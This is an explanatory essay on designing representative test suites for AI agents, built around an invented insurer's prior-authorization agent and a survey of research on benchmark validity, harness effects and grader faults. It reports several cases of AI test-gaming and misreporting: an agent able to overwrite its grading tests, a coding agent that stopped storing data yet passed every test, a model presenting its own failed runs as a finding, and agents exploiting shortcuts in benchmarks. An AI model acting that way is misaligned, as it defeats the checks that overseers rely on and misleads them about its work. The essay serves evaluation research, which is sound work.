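# Testing AI agents on the tasks they will be deployed to do, where errors are costly

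## What is a task-representative test suite for an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and acting on their results. A task-representative test suite is a set of test cases that an organisation chooses so that an agent's results support conclusions about how well it would do a specific job. Organisations now give agents jobs in insurance, health care, finance, software operations and customer service, where a wrong action can do serious harm, but most published scores come from tests of other work. Building a representative suite draws on software testing, statistics and the measurement theory that psychologists developed for their tests.

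In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026), a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues found no consensus on the definition of "agent" and prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree. Some definitions stress tool use, while others stress planning or continual learning. The description in *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, is enough for testing. Under that description, an agent system consists of at least one generative model plus software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The notice covers only systems whose actions can make persistent changes outside the system itself, and these are the systems that make testing hard.

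The example from here on is an invented health insurer. American insurers often require doctors to get approval before giving an expensive treatment, which is called prior authorization. This insurer wants an agent to process the requests. For each one, the agent checks whether the patient's plan covers the treatment and compares the doctor's notes with the insurer's written criteria for medical need. It then approves the request, refuses it, or escalates it to a nurse, who decides. The agent's approvals and refusals go into the claims system and to the doctor immediately, without anyone checking them first.

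Real insurers are close to doing this. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Humana, Ochsner partner on AI prior authorization pilot*, that the insurer Humana and the hospital group Ochsner are trying out AI that largely automates prior authorization requests, and that Humana is already talking to other hospital systems. KFF (2026) reports in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* that the use of AI in claims review is growing.

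### How testing an agent differs from testing a model that answers questions

A question-answering model can be tested by comparing its answers with a key. An agent has to get a whole chain of steps right, and it can pass most of them and still fail the task. *HealthAdminBench* breaks 135 tasks in prior authorization, appeals against refusals and orders for medical equipment into 1,698 checks, between 12 and 13 per task. The best agent on single checks passed 82.8% of them, while the best agent on whole tasks completed only 36.3%. Anyone who saw only the first figure would badly overrate these agents. If each check were an independent draw at 82.8%, an agent would complete a task of average length only about 9% of the time, so the failures are probably concentrated in the harder tasks.

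An agent also changes other systems, and its account of what it did may be wrong. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. The insurer's agent might report an approval that never reached the claims system, or enter a correct approval under the wrong patient's number. A tester therefore needs a working copy of the claims system, and must inspect it after each attempt and restore it to its original state before the next.

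An agent's results can also vary between attempts, because a model's output is partly random and a small early difference can change what the agent does later. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates a job very close to the insurer's. On the insurer's side, an agent takes in a request, checks the plan's policy, passes the case through nurse and physician reviewers and issues a determination, and it cannot undo a step once it has submitted it. Each agent attempted each of 25 such cases three times. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 41.3% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 in 32.0%. Claude solved 10 cases every time, 1 sometimes and 14 never, while GPT-5.5 solved 3 every time, 9 sometimes and 13 never. Both models now have successors and 25 cases is a small sample, but this difference in consistency matters to anyone running a claims department. The insurer can learn which cases a consistent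 agent fails and send those to the nurse, but it can't do this with an erratic agent, because the cases it fails change from one attempt to the next.

A *task* is one test case, with its instruction, starting state, available tools and success criterion. One task for the insurer might be a request for a knee scan for a fictional patient whose cover lapsed last month. The agent succeeds if it refuses the request and leaves every other record alone. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. The *trace* is the full record of a run, including the tool calls and their results. The *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses "run" for one pass through a whole set of tasks.

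### Why the whole configuration is the thing to test

A model needs other software to look up a patient's coverage. This software, which researchers call a harness or scaffold, selects the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls and ends the run. The *deployed configuration* is the whole system that will run: the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, checks and human reviewers. For the insurer, it includes the wording of the instructions, the coverage database, the permission to refuse without a second signature, and the nurse.

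Published scores are usually labelled with only the model's name, but the rest of the configuration can change them substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% in a harness where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 98.6%, at the same reasoning setting, in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. ARC Prize considers both scores valid, the first for comparing models through one minimal interface and the second for measuring how well this model does with the features its maker designed for it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a similar case in programming, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The paper criticises the incompatible ways people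 interpret such a score, sometimes as a property of the model and sometimes as a property of the agent they are about to deploy.

Researchers dispute how general these effects are. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst; for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points. Liu and Han object to comparisons of this kind because almost nobody reruns the same harness to see how much the results vary without a change of harness. When they did this on 45 hard programming tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, whether they switched harnesses or reran the same one.

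Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of their seven harnesses even if all seven were equally good. Chance presumably explains some of their smaller gaps, but not the 39-point one. Liu and Han themselves found real effects in particular pairings. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals with one model and 14 points above one of them with another. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran every pairing of five models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. They attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model.

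The dispute matters less to the insurer than it might seem. If a harness's effect depends on the model inside it, no one can infer that effect from tests of a different harness and model. Liu and Han also compared three finished products for the same trade, whereas an insurer writes its own instructions and sets its own permissions. Their result gives no reason to think that different instructions or permissions are interchangeable.

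Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put the choice between model and configuration into statistical form. They ask how far a ranking would survive a change in the conditions of the test, and measure this with the coefficient

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_o^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

where σ²ₒ is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things one is ranking, and σ²_δ is the variance from everything else that could change their order. A value of 1 means a perfectly stable ranking. Across the benchmarks they analysed, the coefficient lay between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, and between 0.15 and 0.84 for models considered apart from any harness. The fit between a model and its harness is noise to someone who is ranking models, but to someone who is buying the pair it is part of the goods. More tasks would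 not repair the ranking of models either: even an unlimited supply of similar ones would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses.

An agent's safety also depends on its configuration. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments at OpenAI, a measured tendency to compromise computer systems outside the assignment could be more than a hundred times lower under the production harness and prompt than under the company's research set-up. A change of prompt or permissions could also increase this tendency, and a test of the research set-up would not detect the increase.

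### Benchmarks, representative suites and regression sets

A *benchmark* is a published set of tasks for comparing systems in general. The insurer can use one to shortlist systems. A *representative test suite* is a set of tasks for estimating how one configuration will perform in one deployment. Here, the insurer wants to estimate how often the agent will decide its treatment requests correctly and what kinds of mistakes it will make. A *regression set* is a fixed set of tasks that a team reruns after every change to check that what used to work still works.

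These kinds of test differ most clearly in how difficult they need to be. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) cites advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that the best models should score no more than about 10% on a new benchmark, to leave room to measure progress. Anthropic wants a pass rate close to 100% on a regression set, so that any drop signals a problem. A representative suite has no ideal pass rate. Its tasks have to represent the requests the insurer receives, including the dull ones, in known proportions. Testers call the description of that mix an operational profile.

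A good result on one kind of test therefore cannot replace a result on another. Suppose the insurer's agent passes 99% of its regression set. The team filled that set with cases the agent already handled, so the figure is a poor guide to its error rate on next month's requests. El Filali and Bedar blame much of the confusion about AI testing on this sort of substitution. They distinguish regression testing, leaderboards for choosing between models, and scientific assessment of what AI can do. Their list omits the deployer's question, whether this system will do this job, which helps explain why people use a leaderboard to answer it.

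### What it means for a test to be valid

*Construct validity*, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. If the insurer says its suite measures correct decisions but the grader checks only that the agent reached some decision, the suite actually measures completion. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates "success" in such work into whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to a decision. An agent might reach the right refusal without opening the doctor's notes, or follow every rule and then approve a borderline case that it should have escalated. A grader that looks only at the final state would pass the agent that skipped the notes.

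*Content validity* is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a benchmark presented as a measure of tool use that samples only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically. An insurer's suite would have the same fault if it contained only complete, legible requests, which a program can mark without help, while many real requests have pages missing.

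A test has *criterion validity* when its results agree with an outside measure of what it is meant to test. That measure can be available at the same time, such as experienced physicians' verdicts on the same requests. It can also come later, such as the share of the agent's refusals overturned on appeal over the following year, in which case the term is predictive validity. Deployers need this kind of validity most, but it is also the hardest to establish in advance, and Tabassi and colleagues list it among the open research problems for agents.

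Representativeness is distinct from reliability, the tendency of a test to give the same result when repeated under the same conditions. An agent might score 93% every week for a year on a suite of complete and legible requests, and that score could still misstate how well it does the job. Hardy and colleagues report high reliability coefficients for fixed systems, but they also say that stable results on benchmark-like tasks do not show that a benchmark represents real use.

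### What makes a deployment high-stakes

Errors are costly when they do severe harm, can't be undone, or come to light late. El Filali and Bedar name severity, likelihood and time to impact as the concerns of a risk assessment. A test suite can be used to estimate likelihood. Severity and the chance of putting an error right depend on the job, so the people who build the suite have to find out about both from those who do the work now. They can't assume that an agent's actions are reversible. In its notice, NIST asks the industry what progress it has made in undoing or rolling back agents' unwanted actions.

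The insurer's possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do, whether it can be undone, and how easily the insurer can detect them. A wrong approval costs the insurer the price of a treatment, and the payment appears in its accounts. A needless escalation takes some of the nurse's time and delays the decision by a few days. It is part of governance overhead, the burden of checks and approvals. A wrong refusal can hold up treatment for cancer, and although the insurer can reverse the decision in a minute, the patient has still lost weeks. The insurer learns of the mistake if a doctor appeals, but it may not if the patient gives up, because the closed file looks like a correct refusal.

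Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has been testing AI in the prior authorization, or preapproval, of several services. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. Federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs. Both sides are concerned about real harms, which fall on different people. Two versions of the insurer's agent could make the same number of mistakes on the same test suite but do very different amounts of harm, if one errs by escalating too often and the other by refusing.

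## Why can a high benchmark score mislead about a different job?

A benchmark can have clear tasks, correct answers and fair graders and still be a poor guide to a job that its makers did not have in mind. (Many benchmarks also have faulty tasks and graders, which is a separate problem.) There is no standard amount to subtract from a benchmark score to predict performance on a job, because the two differ in several ways at once, and each difference can make the score too high or too low. For example, if an agent completes 80% of a published set of office tasks, an insurer cannot subtract 10 points and expect 70% on its own treatment requests.

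### How a benchmark can differ from the job

The most obvious difference between a benchmark and a job is subject matter. An agent that writes excellent software may be poor at comparing a doctor's notes with written criteria, in which case its programming score overstates how well it would do that job. A low score can also mislead. An agent that fails a benchmark of graduate-level science might handle knee scans perfectly well, because the job doesn't require that science.

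Even when a benchmark covers the same subject as the job, its score can mislead if the mix of cases is different. Suppose an agent decides 95% of complete requests correctly, but only 60% of requests with pages missing. It would score 91.5% on a benchmark where nine requests in ten are complete. If half of the insurer's own requests have pages missing, it would get 77.5% of them right. On a benchmark whose makers chose hard cases, with only one complete request in ten, it would score 63.5%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a real example, APEX-Agents, whose makers used language models to make its banking, consulting and legal tasks harder. Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this pulled the tasks away from ordinary work.

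Tools and data usually make a benchmark easier than the job, because its makers tend to supply every document the agent needs and remove personal details and clutter. But an agent can also have worse tools in the test than it would have at work. Brand and Burnham note that agents in one benchmark of design projects had to use weaker programs because they worked on a Linux computer, where Photoshop does not run. If the insurer gives its agent a purpose-built connection to the claims system, the agent might do better than one would expect from any published score.

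Task length alone predicts little about an agent's score. Longer tasks do give an agent more chances to go wrong, so a benchmark of short tasks should overstate how well it will do on long ones. But in February 2026 the best agent scored 30% on APEX-Agents, whose tasks take an expert about two hours, and 74% on another benchmark whose tasks take about seven hours.

These benchmarks mostly leave out the people an agent works with. The agent gets one instruction, works alone and hands in the result. An agent working for an insurer would have an easier job than the test if a doctor's office promptly answered a question about a missing page, and a harder one if the office sent a second form that contradicted the first.

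Finally, the benchmark and the job may have different standards for acceptable work. If graders give marks for each correct part, a decision letter can score highly even though no manager would send it. Graders may also fail a letter that a manager would readily accept if they compare it with a specialist's best work.

### Which kinds of work benchmarks cover

Researchers have measured subject matter more fully than the other differences. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. The researchers built two classifications from O\*NET, a government database of occupations and the activities each involves. One divides 23 job families into occupations and their specific duties, and the other divides four broad skills, such as interacting with others, into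 41 finer ones. The language model GPT-5 read each task's instruction and listed every category that applied.

Many large benchmarks repeat the same sort of task, so the researchers sampled tasks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added hardly any new categories. This left 10,288 tasks to label. They then compared the number of examples in each job family with how many people work in it and what they earn.

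Computer and mathematical work, mainly programming, dominated the benchmarks, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%. The researchers attribute this shortage to benchmark makers preferring work that they can specify in a few sentences and check automatically. A lack of digital work doesn't explain it, since they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. The benchmarks also heavily over-represent the skills of getting information and working with computers, and rarely test interacting with others. An agent's average score across the available benchmarks is therefore close to a programming score.

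These figures depend on labels from a language model, and some tasks have no single right label. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or computing. GPT-5 also found no suitable job family for 8% of the examples. The researchers had people check a sample of the labels, but the paper's main text and appendix describe this check differently. The main text reports about 90% agreement, with two annotators and 90 examples, while the appendix reports 92% to 93%, with three annotators and 20 examples from each benchmark. In the appendix's version, the annotators judged labels the model had already proposed, which probably raised agreement.

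With an error rate near 10%, the true share of legal work could easily be double or half the reported 0.3%, but it would still be smaller than computing's share. A more serious limit is that the study counts examples without weighting them by use, so 300 tasks from an obscure benchmark count as much as 300 from one that every AI company reports.

Even a perfect label would show only that a task is relevant to an occupation. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves, and found that 27% of tasks call for just one skill. A task labeled "health insurance" could require the agent only to find a policy number.

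### Whether benchmarks at least rank agents correctly

If every benchmark score were too high by the same amount, a buyer could still use the scores to pick the best agent. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) tested whether this works for routine office tasks. The benchmark, KAMI, has 19 question templates about handling files, finding facts in long texts, and analysing spreadsheets and databases. A program fills in each template 30 times with random values so that a model can't have memorised the answers. Most models attempted all 570 questions eight times.

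Models rank differently on KAMI than on public benchmarks. On BFCLv3, a public benchmark of tool use, the AI developer Qwen reported 65.9 for its small Qwen3 4B model and 63.4 for the older and much larger Qwen2.5 72B. On KAMI, the older model scored 71.1% and the small one scored 37.8%, or 50.5% with its reasoning mode on. Roig concludes that none of the original Qwen3 models beat the older one, but this is slightly too strong because Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 72.7% with reasoning on in the paper's own results.

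Roig also compares KAMI with the telecoms part of TAU2, a benchmark in which agents do customer support. Llama 3.1 70B came second to last of 18 models on TAU2 but third on KAMI. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation calculated from Roig's figures is about 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Using TAU2 scores to choose one of these models for KAMI's tasks would therefore have worked little better than choosing at random.

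Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which has a commercial interest in enterprise benchmarks, and tested mostly open models that are now old. The TAU2 scores are also close together, between 10% and 35%, so some of the differences in ranking may be due to chance. KAMI is also a general benchmark. Adding up sales totals from a database is not obviously closer to prior authorization than handling a telephone customer is. The study is good evidence that two reasonable tests of office agents can disagree about which agent is best, but it gives no reason to trust KAMI over TAU2 for a third job.

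Current models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely on a particular job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. It has also started giving AI models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judging the results as it would an employee's. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on Epoch's own work and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, though the two models roughly tied at the top of the index.

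These percentages are easy to misread. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their account of the previous round, that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard on any task.

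The size of the 17-point gap is less certain than its existence. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had about as many, two tasks on which one model met every item and the other met none would produce an 18-point gap. The October leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%, but their benchmark results differed by subject. Lee put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead on the overall index and three points behind in software engineering (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

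### Benchmarks built to resemble real work

Several groups have tried to close the gap by making benchmarks out of paid or everyday work.

| Test | Tasks | Standard of success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks that experts devised for 44 occupations | Experts prefer the agent's work to a professional's, or call it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Experts judge the work at least as good as the freelancer's | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
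| ShellBench | 100 everyday computer tasks | Graders check correctness and safety | 62.5% (November 2026) |
| Epoch's own work | Tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly | People grade the work as they would an employee's | 82% (November 2026) |

Early results from OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could support opposite views of AI. In September 2025, the newsletter Import AI (2025) took GDPval to mean that AI systems were "extremely close to plugging in as being the same as humans". A month later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index and reported that the best agent could do 2.5% of its freelance projects acceptably. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, while a typical Remote Labor Index project might be to model a pair of earbuds in 3D and animate their features.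 The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index then rose quickly. The best was still 4% in February 2026, but in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Brand and Burnham note that the index's makers had improved the test set-up by adding software and extending the time limit. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with these changes, so most of the later rise presumably came from better agents. The earlier 2.5% score is now far too low as an estimate of what agents can do.

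An insurer can't learn much from the 41.3% either. The index includes only projects whose results a person can judge by looking or listening, and a wrong refusal looks the same as a correct one. GDPval is closer in subject. One of its tasks is to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' reports, which the agent receives with the instruction. But the insurer's agent would have to find the right documents itself, apply this insurer's criteria and record a decision that takes effect at once. Most of what it has to get right is the insurer's policies, and Brand and Burnham observe that the tasks in both benchmarks are separate from any company's policies, processes or strategy.

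ShellBench addresses some of these complaints. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports that the benchmark's tasks draw on more than 10 million user requests, and that each places the agent in a workspace with messy files and conflicting sources. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of the failures involved leaving out information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. The insurer's agent might make the same mistake, reading that a patient has tried physiotherapy and then omitting it from the decision. But the benchmark is a poor guide to how often this would happen at the insurer, because its requests come from the general public and may not match the mix of cases that reaches one claims department.

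ShellBench does not test whether agents that can work in settings closer to personal use would also be more effective for businesses. Vincent Koc of the OpenClaw Foundation, which released ShellBench, told Rubio-Licht that they would be, and he may be right.

More realistic tasks don't settle the choice of model either. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 specialist firms to make 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but the two models' order was reversed on Epoch's work. They also criticize GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because they want to track the most advanced models where those models will matter most. They deliberately leave out government and real estate. These choices are reasonable for people who follow AI progress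 in general, but they weren't made with a claims department in mind.

### When a general benchmark is enough

The insurer should still consult general benchmarks. Somebody else has already paid for them, whereas the insurer would have to pay to run a private test on every candidate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch's own tasks take more work to evaluate than most standard benchmarks. General benchmarks also give every system the same tasks, so an insurer and a bank can discuss the same scores.

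The scores also reflect broad ability to some extent. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, though more for assistants that do separate tasks than for systems that replace whole jobs. Roig's results offer some support for this, despite the paper's argument. The same model came first on both KAMI and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks, and the same model came last on both. The last-placed model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 10.5% on KAMI, and an insurer could rule it out without building a private test.

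General benchmarks are enough for making a shortlist when the candidates' scores differ widely and the benchmarks test abilities the job also requires, such as reading long documents, using tools and following written rules. The insurer must also plan to test the shortlisted models on its own cases. Scores are of little help in choosing among the leading models. The top three on ShellBench were within 1.1 percentage points of each other, but GPT-6.1 Sol, at 61.4%, cost about a sixth as much per attempt as GPT-6 Astra, at 62.5%. For an insurer with many thousands of requests a month, price is a better reason than score to shortlist one of them.

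A shortlist can also leave out the right candidate. Claude 3.5 Haiku was second from the bottom of the Artificial Analysis index among the models Roig compared, yet it scored 75.8% on KAMI, behind only versions of a single Qwen model. A buyer who had kept just the top half of the index would not have tested it. Keeping one or two cheap, low-ranked candidates on the list takes a few extra rounds of testing and guards against this mistake.

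## When does a test score its own tasks wrongly?

Some tests score their own tasks wrongly, so their scores are unreliable even for their intended purpose. Public benchmarks contain many of these errors, and an insurer that writes its own tasks and graders will make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Task validity and outcome validity

After studying 17 widely used benchmarks, Zhu, Jin and colleagues drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist (*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, 2025). The checklist rests on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a run if and only if the run succeeded. A grader can therefore err by passing a failed run (a wrong pass) or by failing a successful one (a wrong fail).

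The insurer could violate either condition. If its test database lacks the patient's plan, no agent can decide the request correctly. If the patient's file still contains the decision a nurse made on the same request last year, an agent can copy it without reading the doctor's notes. Both are failures of task validity. A grader that searches the agent's letter for the word "approved" would pass a letter saying the scan was "not approved", which is a failure of outcome validity.

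The customer-service benchmark τ-bench, an earlier version of the TAU2 benchmark that Roig used, has a well-known scoring fault. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. An agent can pass these tasks without knowing the ticket rules, and the grader passes both a reasoned refusal and no response.

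The insurer can check for this fault by running its test suite on an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort. It should also try an agent that refuses every request and one that escalates every request.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the tests that graded it and score 100% without doing any of the work, though this doesn't show that any published score benefited from the fault. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, changes to websites since its release broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and lowered one agent's score there by 28 percentage points.

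Faulty tasks are also common in benchmarks that people have already reviewed. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, in which 68 were wrong. BIRD's maintainers later changed 21 of these in their own update and left the other 47 as they were. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a newer customer-service benchmark, reports that a manual review of all 580 of its tasks before release led to corrections in 101. A person also attempted some of the tasks that every model had failed, to check that those tasks were possible.

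### What the work requires and what the grader checks

A grader often checks only part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record that makes the missing part visible. It has four fields:

- The *represented activity* is the kind of work that the task stands for.
- The *tested setting* is the materials, tools and role that the agent receives, and the point in the workflow where it starts.
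- The *required work product* is what the work must leave behind for the next person or system.
- The *evaluated result* is the part of that product that the grader checks.

The activity in the insurer's knee-scan task is appraisal, and Hua and colleagues give claims review as an example of it. The setting is a fictional patient's file, the coverage database and the written criteria, and the agent starts when the request arrives. The work product is a decision recorded under the right patient's number, with a reason the doctor can contest. If the grader reads only the decision, comparing the last two fields shows that nothing checks the reason.

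Hua and colleagues tried the record on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. One task asks the agent to write a script that uploads a file of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a correctly formatted, non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares its rows with the original. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first row, and the last scrambled every email address. All three passed every test. When the researchers added one check comparing the rows, the faulty scripts failed and the benchmark's own solution still passed.

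They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of the same type, which involve connecting business services. In 12 tasks, the tests checked all of the content that should match the source. In 10 they checked some of it, and in 3 they checked none. An agent could therefore alter unchecked data and still pass 13 of the 25. In one of these 13, a script that never consulted the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

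The researchers confirmed the fault in two tasks by running scripts, and inferred it in the other 11 from the code. Two of them classified the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of 25. A third later matched the settled classifications on all 25, but used definitions that the team had refined on those same tasks, so the perfect score is weaker evidence. The audit didn't measure how often agents submit wrong data. Of the 13 weak tasks, 11 produce many records, while 10 of the 12 well-checked tasks produce a single record or value. An insurer whose agent processes requests in batches should therefore check every decision in the batch, not just the number of decisions.

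Failing to check a requirement is not always an error in the test. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap only if the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claims include the requirement. One GDPval task is to build a tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants. In practice someone would have to sign off on and archive such a tool, but GDPval's stated claims don't include this, so the omission only limits what we can conclude from the score. The insurer can excuse fewer omissions this way, because it wants to claim that the agent can do the job, and that claim covers nearly everything the job requires.

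### Missing requirements and unrealistic conditions

The APEX-SWE task at least told the agent to upload the right file. A test is harder to repair when nobody has written the requirement down. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made it six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But the new version had stopped storing data, because the test values followed a predictable pattern and the program could calculate each one when the test read it.

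This test had two separate faults, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. First, nobody had written down the requirement that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues call this a requirement gap. Second, the test's values were unrealistic, because real users supply arbitrary values that no program can calculate. The researchers call this a model gap, where "model" means the testers' picture of the environment, not an AI model.

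The insurer could make both mistakes. Suppose that every test request the agent should refuse comes from a template with the "previous treatments" box left blank. An agent could then score well by refusing whenever the box is blank. The insurer can fix this by varying its templates, but it won't discover that way a requirement nobody wrote down, such as that a refusal must name the criterion the patient failed to meet. The nurses who do the job now could probably supply many such requirements, though people think of some only after seeing them broken. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who realises only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval.

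A second AI model does not reliably guard against this. Ion Stoica, one of the paper's authors, told the database story at a conference. Lorica (2026) comments in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that a second agent reviewing the same incomplete requirements may miss the same thing.

### How often verdicts are wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged all 150 from the full traces, including screenshots. Two groups of people independently judged 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed.

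The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of those 23, the agent had succeeded but the grader marked the run as a failure. WebArena, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed the five required book recommendations. In the other 7, the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for instance, was about the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another 5 of the 150 runs were too unclear to judge.

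Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose graders check fields in business software, but 5 among 23 on WebArena, where the grader had rejected acceptable answers because they did not match the expected text. These samples are small, so both rates are rough. The researchers also did not audit any passes, so their study can't show whether the benchmarks' scores were too low overall.

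The best-known correction of τ-bench is *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. A team at Amazon had separately found 24 faulty tasks, and 20 were on both lists.

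Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated the scores of 13 agents without the 25 faulty tasks, which made up half of the test. The average pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five runs of the same task, rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. This implies that the agents had averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

The corrected score may now be too high. The researchers looked for unfair failures and skipped runs that had passed, so they could not catch tasks that an agent passes by doing nothing. Zhu and colleagues count 19 such tasks among the 50. Some may have been removed because of other faults, but any that remain still give credit for doing nothing.

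In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks for misleading passes, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. They counted a case only if there was evidence that the test had left a shortcut open, that the run had benefited from it, and that the grader had given credit for the result. An agent that opened a hidden answer file but did not use it would not count. They made an exception for faulty graders that gave credit for invalid work, where the agent need not have done anything clever.

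They found such a shortcut in 24 of 36 traces on AutoLab, a benchmark that includes optimisation problems. One task was to construct a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best known design, which is public, uses 60 comparisons. The agent wrote it out without any sign of having searched for a solution, and received full marks. This would satisfy someone who just needed a sorting network, but it is no evidence that the agent can discover one.

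The AutoLab figure is uncertain because sampling error alone gives a range of about 50% to 80% with 36 traces, and because Shao and colleagues tested their judge against human labels on other benchmarks. On 53 traces from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research problems, the judge found 29 of the 38 cases in which people had identified copying from a source, and raised 2 false alarms. Shao and colleagues found no shortcuts in five of the groups of traces they audited. Five other groups consisted of traces already picked out as suspicious, so the audit gives no overall rate of shortcuts for agent benchmarks.

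### Finding errors by reading traces

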